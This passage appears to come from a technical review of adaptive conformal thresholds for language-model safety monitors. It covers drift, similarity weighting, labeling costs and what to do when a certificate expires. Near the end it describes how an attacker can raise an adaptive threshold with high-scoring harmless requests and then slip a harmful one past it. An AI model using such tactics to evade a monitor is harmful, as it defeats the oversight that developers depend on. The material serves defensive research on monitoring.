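None of the experiments involved a language model, and in all of them the correct label arrived immediately after each decision. A developer who labels only 6,200 of 100,000 conversations, and does so weeks afterward, will take correspondingly longer to detect a violation.

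### Adjusting the threshold after every label

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, uses each label to move the threshold instead of testing whether it still works. For a limit α on false firings, it keeps a working level a and sets the threshold so that a share a of past harmless scores exceeds it. After each harmless unit, it updates the level:

a_new = a + γ(α − err),

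where err is 1 if the rule fired and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 1% and γ = 0.01, a false firing lowers the level by 0.0099, which raises the threshold. Each pass raises the level by 0.0001, so it takes 99 passes to make up for one false firing.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If a falls below 0, the rule stops firing, and a rises again. If a exceeds 1, the rule fires on everything, and a falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. After T units, the average error differs from α by exactly (a₁ − a_{T+1})/(γT), which in absolute value is at most

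(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (γT).

Opoku and Banahene (2026) give this proof in *PromptShift-CRC* and point out that it holds for any sequence of scores and any way of weighting past data. With the values above, the limit is 100/T, so the average is guaranteed to be within half a percentage point of 1% only after 20,000 labelled harmless units.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a rule that fired on every conversation on one day in every hundred would satisfy it. Like the certificates from test data, it also holds when the score is useless.

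#### Drift over time and transfer to new data

Kotte compared fixed and adaptive thresholds for withholding an output when the model's confidence is too low. A setting fails if too many of the released outputs are wrong. To imitate drift over time, Kotte calibrated on the first 60% of each dataset in its original order and tested on the rest. Fixed thresholds failed in 15 of 25 settings, and adaptive ones in 1. When Kotte made difficult examples up to three times as common, the failure rate of fixed thresholds rose from 8% to 56%, while adaptive thresholds failed less than 12% of the time.

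In the transfers to new datasets described earlier, adaptive and fixed thresholds each failed in 14 of 16 runs, and none of seven step sizes helped. Between 40% and 84% of the outputs were wrong and the limit was 10%, so any valid rule would have had to withhold at least a third of the outputs.

These runs may not have tested the standard method. In Kotte's formula, an error lowers the confidence threshold, so the rule releases more outputs when it should release fewer. The transfer results look like what this formula would produce. In half of the runs, the adaptive rule withheld at most 10% of outputs, although 43% to 73% of those it released were wrong. If the code matches the formula, the good result under drift needs another explanation. The drift figures also come from what Kotte calls the original run, which may have used an earlier version of the code that chose thresholds by an invalid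 procedure.

Correcting the sign would not fix the transfers, because Kotte's update counts every withheld output as error-free. If the method holds the resulting error rate at 10% of all outputs and the rule withholds half of them, 20% of the released outputs are wrong.

A monitor that also received labels for withheld outputs never exceeded the error limit in the 16 transfers. It releases an output only at thresholds where the evidence so far indicates that the error rate is below the limit. On easier data, it released 65% to 97% of outputs. Kotte argues that labels on released outputs alone can never support such a guarantee, since an adversary could make the first released output wrong. That adversary would defeat the fully labelled monitor too, so the proof doesn't show that labelling withheld outputs makes the guarantee possible. The practical case for labelling them is stronger, because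 without those labels a developer can't tell when it is safe to loosen the rule.

#### Weighting past prompts by similarity

Opoku and Banahene asked whether an adaptive threshold improves if it accounts for the content of prompts. Their method gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one and relies on recent prompts when none are similar. They targeted a 10% violation rate, where a violation is a response whose risk score exceeds the threshold.

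Almost all of the reduction in violations came from the updates. On simulated data, the violation rate just after a shift was 9.0% with the full method and 8.8% with plain adaptive thresholds computed from a short window of recent data. When the researchers kept the weights but removed the updates, the rate rose to 21.4%.

In a test on real outputs, GPT-2, a small early language model, continued 4,000 prompts arranged in blocks so that their toxicity changed abruptly. After the changes, the violation rate was 14.4% with a fixed threshold, 9.5% with the full method, and 9.3% with plain adaptive thresholds using a long window. Across the main tests, the full method differed from plain adaptive thresholds of equal strictness by at most about half a percentage point.

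Similarity of topic may be a poor guide to whether the guarantee still holds. Across MMLU subject areas, the median risk score varied from 0.10 to 0.55, but the 90th percentile varied only from 0.955 to 0.980. The threshold depends on the 90th percentile, so even a fixed threshold kept violations at 9.7%.

The study also tested whether a prompt's distance from earlier prompts could warn of violations, which would be useful because it needs no labels. Among the tenth of prompts farthest from earlier ones, the violation rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than among the rest on MMLU, but 4.4 points lower on the toxicity data. Distance therefore can't replace labelled samples, at least with the small models and general-purpose text embeddings in this study.

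### What an adaptive threshold should track

Adjusting the threshold to keep the firing rate constant is appealing because firings are easy to count, but it relaxes the rule just when dangerous inputs become common. Suppose harmless and harmful scores follow bell curves with means of 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a wave of attacks raises the harmful share from 1% to 10%. Keeping the firing rate constant would then require a higher threshold.

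| Situation | Threshold | Firing rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 2.25 | 2% | 23% |
| Attacks, threshold unchanged | 2.25 | 8.8% | 23% |
| Attacks, firing rate held at 2% | 3.84 | 2% | 80% |
| Attacks, harm among passed units held constant | 0.88 | 27% | 2% |

Holding the firing rate at 2% raises the number of missed harmful conversations from about 230 to 8,000 per 100,000. Leaving the threshold unchanged raises it only to about 2,300.

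The usual response is to adjust the threshold using a risk measured on labelled conversations. If the developer uses the rate of false firings on harmless conversations, the threshold stays at 2.25 under the attacks, because the scores of harmless conversations haven't changed. If the developer instead uses the share of passed conversations that are harmful, the threshold falls to 0.88, which makes the rule stricter, as the attacks require.

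This reply is right about the direction, but acting on it would affect many harmless conversations. At a threshold of 0.88, the rule fires on 19% of them. Tracking harm in conversations where the rule doesn't fire also requires labeling them. An adaptive method needs thousands of these labels before its average is informative, and an attack could be over by then.

Even with labels, an attacker can manipulate a threshold that adjusts to the false firing rate. The attacker can send many harmless requests that score high, wait for the threshold to rise, and then send a harmful one. Limiting how far the threshold can rise without human approval would reduce this risk.

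### When a certificate has expired

A certificate expires when a test of this kind raises an alarm, or when the developer changes something that must stay fixed for the certificate to hold, such as the model's weights or the prompt template. The developer can then recalibrate, fall back to a stricter rule, or withdraw the claim.

Recalibration is the only one of these that produces a new certificate. It needs as many labelled units as the first calibration did, and these should be collected after the alarm, because the labels that triggered it are an unusually bad sample. Recalibration worked well when Salem and colleagues moved a threshold to a new subject. But it can't repair a score that no longer separates harmful units from harmless ones, or cover kinds of input missing from the new sample.

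A stricter rule can take effect the same day. The meaning of "stricter" depends on which claim failed, because no change of threshold reduces both false firings and misses. The new error rates are also unknown until someone measures them. Sending borderline cases to a model that costs more to run, as in the cascade of Kramár and colleagues, avoids part of the trade-off between false firings and misses.

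A developer can prepare the fallback by monitoring several thresholds at once, since the same labelled scores show how often each one would have fired. Timans and colleagues do this and drop each threshold when its product reaches 1/δ. If no threshold remains, they take it as a sign that the model itself needs an update. Their guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so a developer who wants to choose freely among ten remaining thresholds would need a stricter alarm level, for instance a product of 200 instead of 20. In the 3% example, this raises the detection time from about 230 conversations to 400.

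Withdrawing the claim makes sense when new labels will take months or when harmful examples are too rare to certify anything. The rule can keep running, because it may still prevent harm. The range claim still holds, and so does the non-interference bound with the current value of φ. But any decision that relied on the withdrawn claim, such as letting an agent work without supervision, needs another justification.
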